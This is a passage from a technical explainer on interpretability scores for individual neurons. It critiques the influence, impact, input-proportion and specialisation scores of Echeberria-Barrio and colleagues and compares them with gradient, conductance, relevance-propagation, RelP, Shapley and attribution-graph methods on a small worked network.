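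In a dense layer every neuron receives the same activations, so input proportion has one value per layer. In the example, all four hidden neurons have an input proportion of 1, because none of the three inputs is zero. A and B both have an input proportion of 0.75, because h4's activation is zero. Input proportion does not depend on the connection weights, so h1 counts as one of A's non-zero inputs even though only h2 and h3 contribute to A.

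The score also records how many neurons are silent and not which ones. If the input changes from (2, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 2), h4 becomes active and h3 falls silent. The prediction changes from A to B, but the input proportion of the output layer is still 0.75. (For the hidden layer it drops from 1 to 0.67, since one of the inputs is now zero.)

How informative the score is depends on the activation function. ReLU produces many zeros, but the sigmoid never outputs zero, so a layer fed by sigmoid neurons has an input proportion of 1 for every image. This was the case for the output layer of the 2024 classifier. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues note that the score was informative in their experiment only about the hidden layer, whose inputs came from VGG16. They expect it to be more useful in classifiers without a sigmoid.

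### Specialisation: how often a neuron is among the most active for a class

Specialisation is the only score that an analyst cannot compute from a single input, because it draws on many images of each class. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used a forerunner of it in their 2022 study. They ran 69,381 test images of breast tissue through the classifier and counted, for each of the two classes, how often each input neuron of the dense block had a non-zero activation. They then looked for neurons with a large difference between the classes.

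Neuron 28 showed the largest difference between the classes. It was active for 73% of the non-cancer images and 20% of the cancer images. Neuron 254 showed the opposite pattern, active for 28% of the non-cancer images and 64% of the cancer images. These neurons tend to be active more often for one class, but none of the ten the study lists is close to exclusive to it.

The 2024 version counts how often a neuron is among the k most active neurons of its layer, rather than how often its activation is non-zero, because every neuron in a sigmoid layer is active for every image. For each class, the analyst finds the fraction of that class's images for which the neuron is in the top k. For the image under study, the neuron's specialisation is that fraction if its activation is not zero, and 0 otherwise. A neuron has one specialisation for each class, so a two-class model produces two scores per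 neuron.

Let k be 2 in the example network. Using invented counts, suppose h2 is among the top two hidden neurons for 70 of 100 class A images and 20 of 100 class B images, while h4 is among them for 20 and 90 respectively. For the input (2, 1, 1), h2 is active and gets specialisations of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B, while h4 is silent and gets 0 for both. For (0, 1, 2), h4 becomes active and gets 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. An active neuron gets these scores even if it is not in the top k for the image under study.

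The second stage still checks whether a neuron's activation is zero, the test that the first stage was meant to replace. In a sigmoid layer no activation is zero, so each neuron has the same specialisation score for every image. The score therefore describes the neuron in general rather than its response to a particular image.

The experiment used k = 10, which is selective in a wide layer. In an output layer of two neurons, however, both are always in the top ten, as all four hidden neurons of the example would be.

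The counting rule closely resembles Summit's Method 1, in which each image votes for a fixed number of its most active channels. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues credit the idea to their own 2022 study. They describe specialisation as showing how active a neuron is when the model predicts a given class. Like Method 1, the rule counts only whether a neuron is among the most active, so a neuron that is always tenth gets the same score as one that is always first.

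### Colours in the drawings

Each score has its own drawing of the behaviour graph, in which node colours show the score. The same colour means different things in different drawings.

| Score | Colours |
|---|---|
| Impact, 2022 | red = low, green = medium, blue = high |
| Impact, 2024 | blue = negative, green = close to zero, red = positive |
| Influence | red = 1, the rest not highlighted |
| Input proportion | one colour for each layer |
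| Specialisation | white = low, red = middling, black = high |

The two impact scales are the most likely to cause mistakes because they run in opposite directions. If we colour the example's hidden layer on its own, h1 scores high in both schemes but is blue in the 2022 scheme and red in the 2024 scheme. h4 is blue in both, which means that it is among the neurons with the highest impact in the 2022 scheme but is the most negative neuron in the layer in the 2024 scheme. The 2025 slides use the 2024 colours.

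## What the formulas imply before any experiment

The scores have short definitions, so a reader can work out much of their behaviour with algebra alone. The results here follow from the formulas as Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues printed them. Their software may have computed something else, and the published statistics suggest that it did for the 2024 impact score.

### The 2024 impact score is activation minus a constant

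The 2024 impact score subtracts the average normalised activation of the layer before. The normalised activations in that layer add up to 1, so if it has m neurons, their average is 1/m for every image. The definition therefore reduces to

impactⱼ = αⱼ − 1/m

The previous layer now enters the formula only through its width, not its activations. This is awkward for a score meant to show how much a neuron changes the values it receives.

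Within a layer, the 2024 impact score ranks neurons exactly as raw activation does, because dividing by a common total and subtracting a common constant both preserve order. In the four-neuron example, h1 ranks first. The score uses no connection weights, so the hidden neurons would keep the same scores even if every weight from them to A and B were zero.

When they introduce their detector, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues write that impact contains more topological information (information about how the neurons connect) than activation does. The claim has some basis for the 2022 formula, which includes the weights. The only information the 2024 formula adds to activation is the width of the previous layer, which is the same for every neuron in a layer and for every image.

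### The 2022 impact score is the bias of any neuron that fires

Let z be a neuron's weighted inputs plus its bias b, so that the weighted inputs alone are z − b. The 2022 score subtracts these inputs from the neuron's output. A ReLU neuron that fires has an output of z, which gives

impact = z − (z − b) = b

A silent neuron has an output of 0 and a z of zero or less, which gives

impact = 0 − (z − b) = b + |z|

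Training fixes the bias, so a neuron gets the same score for every image that makes it fire, however strongly it fires. A silent neuron scores higher the further its inputs push it below zero.

Neuron h4 has a higher impact when it is inactive than when it decides the prediction, although a higher impact is meant to indicate a greater effect on the prediction. For the input (2, 1, 1), h4 is inactive, with z = −1, and its impact is 1. For (0, 1, 2), it fires, adds 10 to the logit of B and decides the prediction, but its impact is 0, which is its bias.

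The formula also affects comparisons between images. In their 2022 study, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues subtract one behaviour graph from another to show what an attack or a defence changed. If the network's weights and biases are the same in both graphs, any hidden neuron that fires in both has a difference of exactly zero, even if its activation has tripled. Input neurons have no incoming connections to subtract, and if their impact is just their activation, every change in them is visible. Such a picture would tend to show more change in the input layer than in the hidden layer, regardless of what the network was doing.

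### When influence flags nobody

As the example's output layer showed, the influence formula flags nobody when the largest share in a layer is already above p, whereas the rule in words flags the most active neuron. In the formula, the number of flagged neurons, r, can then only be 0:

0 ≤ p < α₍₁₎

The printed formula can therefore remove a neuron's flag because the neuron became more active. h1 holds exactly half of the hidden layer's total, and the formula flags it. If its activation rose from 5 to 5.1, its share would be 50.5% and the formula would flag no neurons. The formula also fails at p = 1, which the definition allows, because no sum of shares can exceed 1 and so no value of r satisfies it.

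The two rules differ by at most one neuron per layer. The average influence in the 2024 dataset corresponds to about 57 flagged neurons per graph, so the choice of rule affects at most three of them. This might hardly change a detector's results, but a person looking at the picture would notice the difference, since one of the three is the output neuron for the predicted class.

Input proportion has only one value per layer, as Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues point out, and in their 2024 classifier only the hidden layer's value is informative. Together, the 770 coloured nodes therefore convey just one number per image, the number of VGG16 features that are not zero.

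### Rescaling changes the scores but not the network

For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same input as before. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof for fully connected networks, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) credits the observation to Neyshabur and colleagues.

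Applying the change to h3 with c = 4 raises its incoming weights from (1, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) and lowers its outgoing weights to A and B from 1 to 0.25 each. Its bias stays at zero. The table shows each quantity before and after the change for the original input (2, 1, 1).

| Neuron | Activation | Normalised activation | Influence at p = 0.5 | Impact, 2024 | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
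| h1 | 5 → 5 | 0.50 → 0.31 | 1 → 0 | 0.17 → −0.02 | 0 → 0 |
| h2 | 3 → 3 | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0 → 0 | −0.03 → −0.15 | 6 → 6 |
| h3 | 2 → 8 | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0 → 1 | −0.13 → 0.17 | 2 → 2 |
| h4 | 0 → 0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0 → 0 | −0.33 → −0.33 | 0 → 0 |

The logits are still 8 and 2, and the two networks give the same outputs on every other input. But the influence flag has moved from h1 to h3, and the impact of h1 has changed sign although its own weights are the same.

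Normalisation corrects the earlier example's factor of 10, which applied to a whole layer, but it cannot correct a factor that applies to one neuron. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that each hidden neuron can have its own positive factor. For a single image, rescaling can therefore give the firing neurons of a layer any positive shares that add up to 1, without changing what the network computes. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a neuron with activation a by t/a gives it the share t. Only the silent neurons keep their score of zero. The output layer cannot be rescaled this way because, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) explains, no later layer can undo the change.

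In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) argues that a score for internal units should give the same result for functionally identical networks. Asiaee tests this on pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing neurons. One existing method keeps the neurons whose activations vary most across inputs. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared the sets of neurons the method kept. The overlap (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) was 0.35, compared with about 0.33 for random selection. A score that also includes the outgoing weights kept the same neurons every time. The experiment did not include influence, but influence has the same weakness because it also depends on activation size and ignores the outgoing weights.

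A trained network is unlikely to contain factors of 100, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are of similar overall size. This probably limits the distortion in practice, but it doesn't give an analyst a way to tell how much of a neuron's share comes from its role and how much from its scale.

The 2024 classifier used a sigmoid in its dense layers, and the sigmoid does not have the ReLU property. However, its input features come from VGG16, which uses ReLU, so the rescaling still applies to the input neurons of the dense block. The sigmoid also has a symmetry of its own:

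sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z)

Reversing the signs of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias turns an activation of 0.9 into 0.1. If the neuron's weight to the next layer was 3, it contributed 2.7. Reversing that weight too makes the contribution −0.3, and adding 3 to the receiving neuron's bias restores the total of 2.7. The network computes the same function, but a neuron that ranked near the top of its layer may now rank near the bottom. Even the product of activation and weight changes in this case, because part of the neuron's effect has moved into a bias.

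Other changes leave the network's output the same with any activation function. *Not all solutions are created equal* describes adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, and duplicating a neuron while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. In the example, h1 already has only zero outgoing weights, so it can be removed without affecting the output. Without it, h2 and h3 hold 60% and 40% of the hidden total. The influence rule as stated in words then flags h2, the neuron that decides the prediction, while the printed formula flags no neuron. The 2024 impact of A also falls from 0.55 to 0.47, only because the layer before it now has three neurons instead of four.

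### What dividing by the layer total discards

Normalisation removes the overall strength of a layer, which sometimes matters. If the hidden activations of the example were a tenth as large (0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0), the logits would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of A would drop from 99.75% to about 65%. The shares in the hidden and output layers would stay the same, and so would the influence and 2024 impact scores. A picture coloured by either score would look the same for the confident prediction and the doubtful one.

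Normalising within each layer also hides how much each layer matters. If the weights leaving a hidden layer are close to zero, the next layer's values come almost entirely from its own biases. The shares in the hidden layer still add up to 1, and the influence rule, as stated in words, still flags the neurons that hold the first half of the total. The rule therefore flags neurons in every active layer, even a layer that has almost no effect on the output.

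The widths of the layers also matter. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues do not state the widths of their dense layers, but they can be inferred from the numbers they report. The block has 770 neurons, of which two are outputs. The 75th percentile of input proportion is 0.099609, which matches 51/512, so there are evidently 512 input neurons, leaving 256 for the hidden layer.

In a layer of n neurons the average share is 1/n, so the average 2024 impact is 1/n − 1/m. This is about 0.002 for the hidden layer (1/256 − 1/512) and about 0.496 for the output layer (1/2 − 1/256). An average output neuron scores roughly 250 times as high as an average hidden neuron, purely because its layer is small. The losing class also gets a positive impact unless its share of the output total is less than 0.4%.

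A widening network has the reverse problem. The example goes from three inputs to four hidden neurons, so the average hidden neuron scores 1/4 − 1/3, or about −0.08. The 2024 colour scheme would show such a neuron in blue, suggesting that it counts against the prediction, but its score is negative only because the hidden layer is wider than the layer before it.

### Negative activations and silent layers

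The 2024 paper states that normalised activations lie between 0 and 1 in every layer. This is true for ReLU and sigmoid layers with a positive total, but not for raw logits or for activation functions with negative outputs, such as tanh.

Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, −1 and −1.9. They add up to 0.1, so their shares are 30, −10 and −19. The shares still add up to 1, but they are no longer parts of a whole. At p = 0.5 the influence formula flags no neurons, because the first share is far above the threshold.

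If the third activation is −2.1 instead, the total becomes −0.1 and the shares become −30, 10 and 21. The order has reversed, so the most active neuron now has the lowest share, and the rule in words flags the neuron with the activation of −2.1. At exactly −2, the total is zero and the shares are undefined. Dividing by the sum of absolute values would avoid the reversal, but it would give a different score, with shares that no longer add up to 1.

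The total can also be zero in a ReLU layer. In the example, the input (−1, −1, −1) makes all four hidden neurons output 0, and each share becomes 0/0. The definitions don't cover this case, so a programmer has to choose a value. Zero is a natural choice, but the shares in that layer then add up to 0 instead of 1, and the 2024 impact scores of A and B need a different subtraction.

### The published impact values do not fit the formula

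Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues report a minimum impact of −0.998, which is below the formula's limit of −1/m. With the inferred widths, that limit is −1/512 (about −0.002) in the hidden layer and −1/256 (about −0.004) in the output layer, so the reported value is about 250 times the output layer's limit. If the input neurons' missing average counts as zero, their impact is never negative, so they can't account for the value either.

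The mean is wrong as well. With the printed formula, the impacts in the hidden layer add up to 1 − 256/512 = 0.5 for every image, and those in the output layer to 1 − 2/256, or about 0.992. The input neurons add either 0 or 1 to the total, depending on whether the software sets their scores to zero or to their shares. The mean over all 770 neurons must therefore be about 0.0019 or 0.0032. The reported mean is −6.4 × 10⁻¹², which is zero apart from rounding.

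Even the reported maximum impact, 0.498, looks doubtful. The winning output neuron always has at least half of the output total, so its impact should be at least 0.496. A maximum of 0.498 would mean that the winning class never had more than 50.2% of the total in any graph. It would be very strange for a trained classifier to come that close to a tie on every image.

The obvious mistakes do not explain these figures. If the software had subtracted the neuron's share from the average, large negative values would be possible, but no score could exceed 0.004. If it had subtracted the sum of the previous layer's shares instead of their average, the minimum could be near −1, but the mean would be about −0.33. A mean of zero suggests that positive and negative scores cancel within each graph. That could happen if the software compared what each neuron sends along its edges with what it receives,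 since every amount would count once as sent and once as received. This is only a guess, but it could be checked by reading the code.

Because of this discrepancy, the algebra proves only that the printed formula for 2024 impact ranks neurons in the same order as activation. The scores used for the coloured drawings and those given to the detector may not follow that order. The statistics for influence and input proportion do not conflict with their definitions in a comparable way.

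### Why a detector may not need more

A good defence of the 2024 scores is that Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues designed them as inputs to a detector. A detector needs numbers that tend to differ between ordinary and altered images, not an explanation of why the classifier's output was "cancer". A summary of the activations that takes little compute may be enough.

Most of the problems above matter less for that purpose. The detector examines one fixed classifier, so the scale of each neuron is the same in training and in use. If h3 always has four times the activation it would have in an equivalent network, the detector can learn what is normal for h3. It can also learn that output neurons score higher than hidden ones. Even an irrelevant neuron like h1 could help if an attack disturbs it.

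The scores overlap more than their names suggest. Under the printed definitions, adding 1/m to the 2024 impact of every neuron in a layer recovers the shares, and sorting the shares gives influence. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so cutting a continuous score into zeros and ones can weaken the correlation without adding any information. This could explain the fairly low correlations that Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues found between the scores, which they took as a sign that the scores give different information. A detector may still benefit from receiving both scores, because it then doesn't have to learn the sorting. In the tests reported in Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues' 2025 slides, leaving out either influence or impact made some attacks harder to detect.

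Activations may not be the best basis for a detector. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) argues that they miss information about how a network processes an input. It instead represents the computation for each input as a single matrix, and tests this approach by detecting adversarial examples for dense networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing.

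## Scores that trace a neuron's effect to the output

A detector can work from activations alone, but explaining a prediction also requires accounting for what later layers do with each activation. Several scores do this. Their designers started from different requirements, so the scores can differ for the same neuron.

The four-neuron example shows where they disagree. For the input x = (2, 1, 1), the logits of A and B are 8 and 2, and the scores have to explain the difference of 6. h3 adds 2 to both logits and cancels out, and h1 has no connection to either. This leaves

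A − B = 2·h2 − 5·h4

where h2 = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + 1) = 3 and h4 = ReLU(x₃ − x₁) = 0.

### Activation times weight

The simplest score multiplies a neuron's activation by its outgoing weight. For the difference between logits A and B, this weight is the neuron's weight to A minus its weight to B. Neuron h2 scores 3·2 = 6, and the other hidden neurons score 0. The influence score at p = 0.5 instead flags only h1.

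The scores add up to the difference they are meant to explain, apart from any output biases. Rescaling a single neuron leaves them unchanged, as in the earlier example with h3.

However, the method works only for the layer directly before the logits. For earlier layers, scores usually replace the weight with the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes in activation, and the scores below differ mainly in how they deal with this limitation.

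### The averaged gradient

Leino, Sen and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), proposed a score called distributional influence. It has nothing to do with the dense-network influence score, and it does not use the size of the activation at all. The analyst cuts the network at a layer, so that h computes the layer's activations from the input and g computes some quantity of interest from those activations. The score of neuron j is

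χⱼ = average of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x), over a chosen distribution of inputs x

where zⱼ is the neuron's activation. The distribution can be a single image, all images of a class or the whole dataset. The quantity of interest can be the score for one class or the difference between two classes.

The choice of quantity can change which neurons rank highest. Leino and colleagues examined a photograph that the VGG16 network classified as a sports car. The two channels with the most influence on "sports car" responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they asked instead what favoured "sports car" over "convertible", the most influential channel responded to the hard roof.

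Leino and colleagues derived the score from axioms. Three of them cover scores for inputs:

- In a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
- If two models have the same gradient for an input everywhere in the distribution, the input has the same influence in both.
- The influence over a mixture of distributions is the matching mixture of influences.

Only the averaged gradient satisfies all three axioms. The proof starts at a single point, where a linear model can have the same gradient as the network. The first axiom gives the influence in the linear model, and by the second, the influence in the network at that point is the same. Any distribution is a mixture of single points, so by the third axiom the influence over the distribution is the average of the influences at those points.

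Two further axioms extend the result to hidden neurons. One requires a neuron's score to be the same wherever the analyst cuts the network, as long as the neuron and its effect on the output do not change. The other requires a hidden neuron that perfectly reproduces an input to have the same influence as that input.

In the example, the gradients of A − B with respect to the four hidden activations are 0, 2, 0 and −5. They are the same for every input because this layer feeds the logits directly, so the gradient is the weight. h4 therefore has the highest absolute score, even though it is inactive. It is a reasonable answer to which neuron the output is most sensitive to, since raising h4 by 1 would lower the difference by 5, but not to which neurons produced the 6. Leino and colleagues call these two questions influence and attribution, and suspect that both have uses.

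The averaged gradient also changes under rescaling. Multiplying h4's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 gives an equivalent network, but h4's score changes from −5 to −0.5, which ranks it below h2.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the scores in a hidden layer to add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. They started from integrated gradients, a method for scoring inputs. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input x. The score of input i is

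IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

where F is the output. Every input's score flows through the hidden layer, and the chain rule splits it into the parts that flow through each neuron. A neuron's conductance is the sum of its parts over all inputs.

Averaging along a line helps with saturation, where an output depends on a neuron but no longer responds to small changes in it. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2x and the output is y capped at 1. The paper prints the cap as a maximum, but the example needs a minimum. At x = 1, y is above the cap, so the gradient and activation times gradient are both zero. But as x rises from 0 to 1, y raises the output from 0 to 1, so conductance gives y a score of 1.

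The original calculation was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is just the rate at which input i changes along the line. Multiplying it by the neuron's response to that input, and summing over inputs, gives the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. Conductance is therefore

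conductanceⱼ = ∫ (∂F/∂aⱼ) · (daⱼ/dt) dt

with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along whatever path the activations take as the input moves. In practice, an analyst moves the input in small steps, multiplies each change in the neuron's activation by the current gradient, and adds up the results. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes how to extend conductance to groups of neurons in a layer and to sequences of neurons across several layers.

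Even the simpler form takes many passes through the network. Shrikumar and colleagues found that it took 564 seconds with ten steps on a handwritten-digit classifier, although they expected better batching to reduce this. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with a baseline without integrating along a path, took about 15 seconds. But DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which Asiaee argued a score should avoid.

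With a baseline of zero for all three inputs, h2 has a conductance of 4 in the example, and the other neurons have 0. The bias of h2 gives it an activation of 1 at the baseline, where A − B is 2. Conductance measures only the rise in A − B from 2 to 6, while activation times weight gives h2 the full 6.

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised the averaged gradient for getting signs wrong. If a network computes −x and passes it to a neuron that leaves it unchanged, moving x from 0 to 1 produces an output of −1. The gradient with respect to that neuron is +1, while its conductance is −1. Leino and colleagues replied that they saw no reason for sensitivities to add up to the output. They also objected that the axioms behind integrated gradients do not keep the scores tied to realistic inputs. This objection is partly persuasive for images, since a photograph faded halfway to black may be unlike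 anything in the training data. In the GoogLeNet ablation test described earlier, the correlation with the fall in the logit was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for the gradient averaged along the same kind of path.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, needs no baseline. It starts with a logit as the relevance of an output neuron and works backwards. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

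Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ wⱼᵢ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron j received, including its bias. The shares for each neuron j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if it includes the biases' shares. This property is called relevance conservation.

Relevance propagation divides by a total, as the dense-network scores do, but its total is the sum of contributions to a particular neuron. The shares therefore depend on the weights, and a neuron like h1 receives no relevance. Contributions can cancel, which may leave the total, zⱼ, close to zero and make the shares very large. To deal with this and other sources of noise, variants of the rule add a small amount to the denominator (the ε-rule) or favour positive contributions (the γ-rule).

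In the example, propagating A's logit and subtracting the result for B gives h2 a relevance of 6. Its weighted sum of 3 came in equal parts from x₂, x₃ and the bias, so each gets 2. Gradient times activation gives the same values. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) points out that the basic rule for linear layers is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient. ReLU does not alter this, because it multiplies each sum by 1 or 0. For a dense ReLU classifier, basic relevance propagation therefore gives the same scores as gradient times activation, and its advantages appear in networks with other operations.

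### How RelP scores neurons in language models

Besides dense layers, language models contain attention, which moves information between words, and operations that rescale activations. Researchers often study these models by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each component's difference in activation by the gradient, but gradients can be unreliable in large models.

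RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps that formula and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation:

RelP score = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · ρ

The software computes ρ in one backward pass, treating certain parts of the network as constants. Treating each part as a constant fixes a case where gradient times input does not sum correctly.

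The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. For an input of 2 it outputs 1.76, but its slope there is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18. RelP treats the sigmoid factor, 0.88, as a constant, so it recovers the output of 1.76 exactly.

Normalisation layers cause a worse problem because they divide activations by a measure of their overall size. Doubling every input leaves the output almost unchanged, so gradient times input, summed over the inputs, is roughly zero and the relevance is lost. To avoid this, RelP treats the divisor as a constant, and it does the same with the attention weights.

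Where the model multiplies two activations, gradient times input counts the product twice. If the activations are 3 and 2, each gets a score of 6. RelP gives each a score of 3.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts in which a language model had to identify who received an object. For the outputs of the dense blocks in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gap was smaller for some other components and models.

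That test scored whole blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, were the first to apply RelP to individual neurons, using Llama 3.1 8B. On a grammar task built from pairs of prompts, about 200 neurons chosen by their RelP scores reproduced almost all of the model's behaviour. Integrated gradients did less well in most of their comparisons and needed ten backward passes where RelP needed one. When there is no second prompt, the researchers compare each activation with zero, so the score is the activation times ρ. This is essentially activation times weight, extended through the rest of the model.

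Researchers had widely regarded single neurons in language models as poor units for explanation, and preferred features extracted by a separately trained model. Arora and colleagues found that neurons could do about as well as features. They point out that one prominent comparison had selected its neurons with an activation threshold. The threshold may have made neurons look worse than they are, though the comparison involved other models and so does not isolate the threshold's effect.

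*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automatic pipeline, now also starts from RelP scores. It keeps the neurons whose scores exceed a set fraction, by default 0.5%, of the combined value of the model's top five logits. It then groups neurons with similar roles and uses language models to describe each group. Because the cut-off depends on the output, a layer that contributes little can have no selected neurons, which the influence rule does not allow.

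### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. To apply them to a network, an analyst treats neurons or inputs as players and the output as the payoff. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the output when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between the output with all players present and the output with none.

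In the example's hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to A − B does not depend on which other neurons are present, so the order makes no difference and h2's score is again 6.

| Score for A − B | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence at p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Activation times weight | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Averaged gradient | 0 | 2 | 0 | −5 | |
| Conductance, zero baseline | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
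| Relevance propagation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

(The influence score does not depend on the choice of output, so its row would be the same for any pair of classes.)

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of players, which means about 10⁷⁷ runs for a layer of 256 neurons. Analysts can reduce the number of runs by sampling combinations or by scoring units larger than neurons. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored single neurons in small dense networks that classify handwritten digits. In Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, they scored 256 "experts", large blocks of the network that the model switches on as needed.

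For the digit classifiers, the Shapley values measured each neuron's contribution to accuracy over many images rather than to the logit for one. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, tended to depend on the same neurons. Dixit and colleagues also compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its weights. In networks of up to 50 hidden neurons trained without a penalty on large weights, the two were almost uncorrelated, so weights alone can be as poor a guide to a neuron's contribution as activations alone.

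### The input that keeps h4 silent

Most of the scores agree about the hidden layer because it feeds the logits directly. The inputs, one layer further back, interact. The first input, x₁, affects A − B only through h4, which is active when x₃ is greater than x₁.

If we set x₁ to zero, h4's activation rises from 0 to 1 and adds 5 to B's logit. Both logits also lose the 2 points that came through h3. The new logits are 6 for A and 5 for B, so the difference falls from 6 to 1 and the probability of A falls from 99.75% to 73%. Setting either of the other inputs to zero lowers the difference by only 2.

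| Score for A − B | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence at p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Fall when the input is set to zero | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The gradient does not capture the effect of x₁ because h4 stays inactive when x₁ changes slightly. Integrated gradients does not capture it either, because x₁ is twice as large as x₃ all along the straight line from zero to (2, 1, 1), so h4 stays inactive there too.

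Shapley values detect x₁ because they average over different combinations of inputs. x₁ adds 5 if x₃ is already present and nothing otherwise, which averages to 2.5. x₃ adds 2 if x₁ is already present, but without x₁ it activates h4 and lowers the difference by 3, so its average is −0.5. This negative score is debatable, since h4 was inactive for the actual input and x₃ did not lower the difference. The score also depends on combinations such as x₁ = 0 with x₃ = 1, which a real network might never receive.

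The simple influence score flags x₁, the input that matters most by the removal test, but only because x₁ makes up half of the input total. If h4 had no connection to B, x₁ would have no effect on the difference, yet the score would still flag it. In the hidden layer, the score does not flag h4.

A different baseline would let the gradient-based methods detect x₁'s effect as well. With the baseline (0, 1, 1), where only x₁ is missing, integrated gradients gives x₁ the full 5. Conductance gives that 5 to h4, because h4's activation falls from 1 to 0 between the baseline and the input, and each unit of activation lowers the difference by 5. An inactive neuron can therefore receive credit for being inactive, but only if the analyst picks a baseline at which it is active, and a black image may not be such a baseline.

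### Normalising effects instead of activations

Dividing by a total is a reasonable way to make scores comparable, and it works as easily for effects as for activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. Its method draws an attribution graph, a term Hohman and colleagues also used for Summit. Summit's graph summarises a class of images, whereas a language-model attribution graph shows the interactions behind a model's output on one prompt, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such graphs.

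The nodes are the words or word fragments of the prompt, the active features, the possible next words and some error terms. The features come from a substitute for the model's dense blocks, trained to reproduce their outputs, and the error terms cover what it fails to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention and the normalisation divisors fixed, so that the effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is then

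edge = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the total weight of the connections between them. This is activation times weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its input.

Such a graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it:

1. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. The edges into each node now add up to 1.
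2. They multiply these shares along each path from a node to the output, and add up the results for all paths. This sum is the node's influence on the output. If several next words are possible, they weight each one by its probability.
3. They sort the nodes by influence and keep those that hold the top 80% of the total.
4. They score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the edges that hold the top 98%.

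There is no need to list the paths in step 2. If the matrix M holds the shares, its powers M², M³ and so on cover paths of two steps, three steps and more, and

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

For logit A in the example, the rule gives h2 a share of 6/8 and h3 a share of 2/8. Ignoring biases, h2 gets half of its input from x₂ and half from x₃, while h3 gets all of its from x₁.

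| Node | Influence on A | Running share of the total | Kept at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 | 0.75 | 37.5% | yes |
| x₂ | 0.375 | 56.25% | yes |
| x₃ | 0.375 | 75% | yes |
| h3 | 0.25 | 87.5% | no |
| x₁ | 0.25 | 100% | no |
| h1 | 0 | 100% | no |

x₁ feeds h1 strongly, but every path through h1 ends in a weight of zero, so h1 comes last. The published pseudocode keeps nodes whose running share is at or below the threshold, which leaves out the node that crosses it. The printed formula for the dense-network influence score does the same.

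Both this procedure and Summit's normalise, sort and cut. They differ in what they normalise and where they start.

| | Summit | Language-model attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | a class of images | one prompt |
| Divides by a total | channel activations in a layer | effects on a receiving node |
| Combines connections with | PageRank | products of shares along paths |
| Connects to the output | no | yes |
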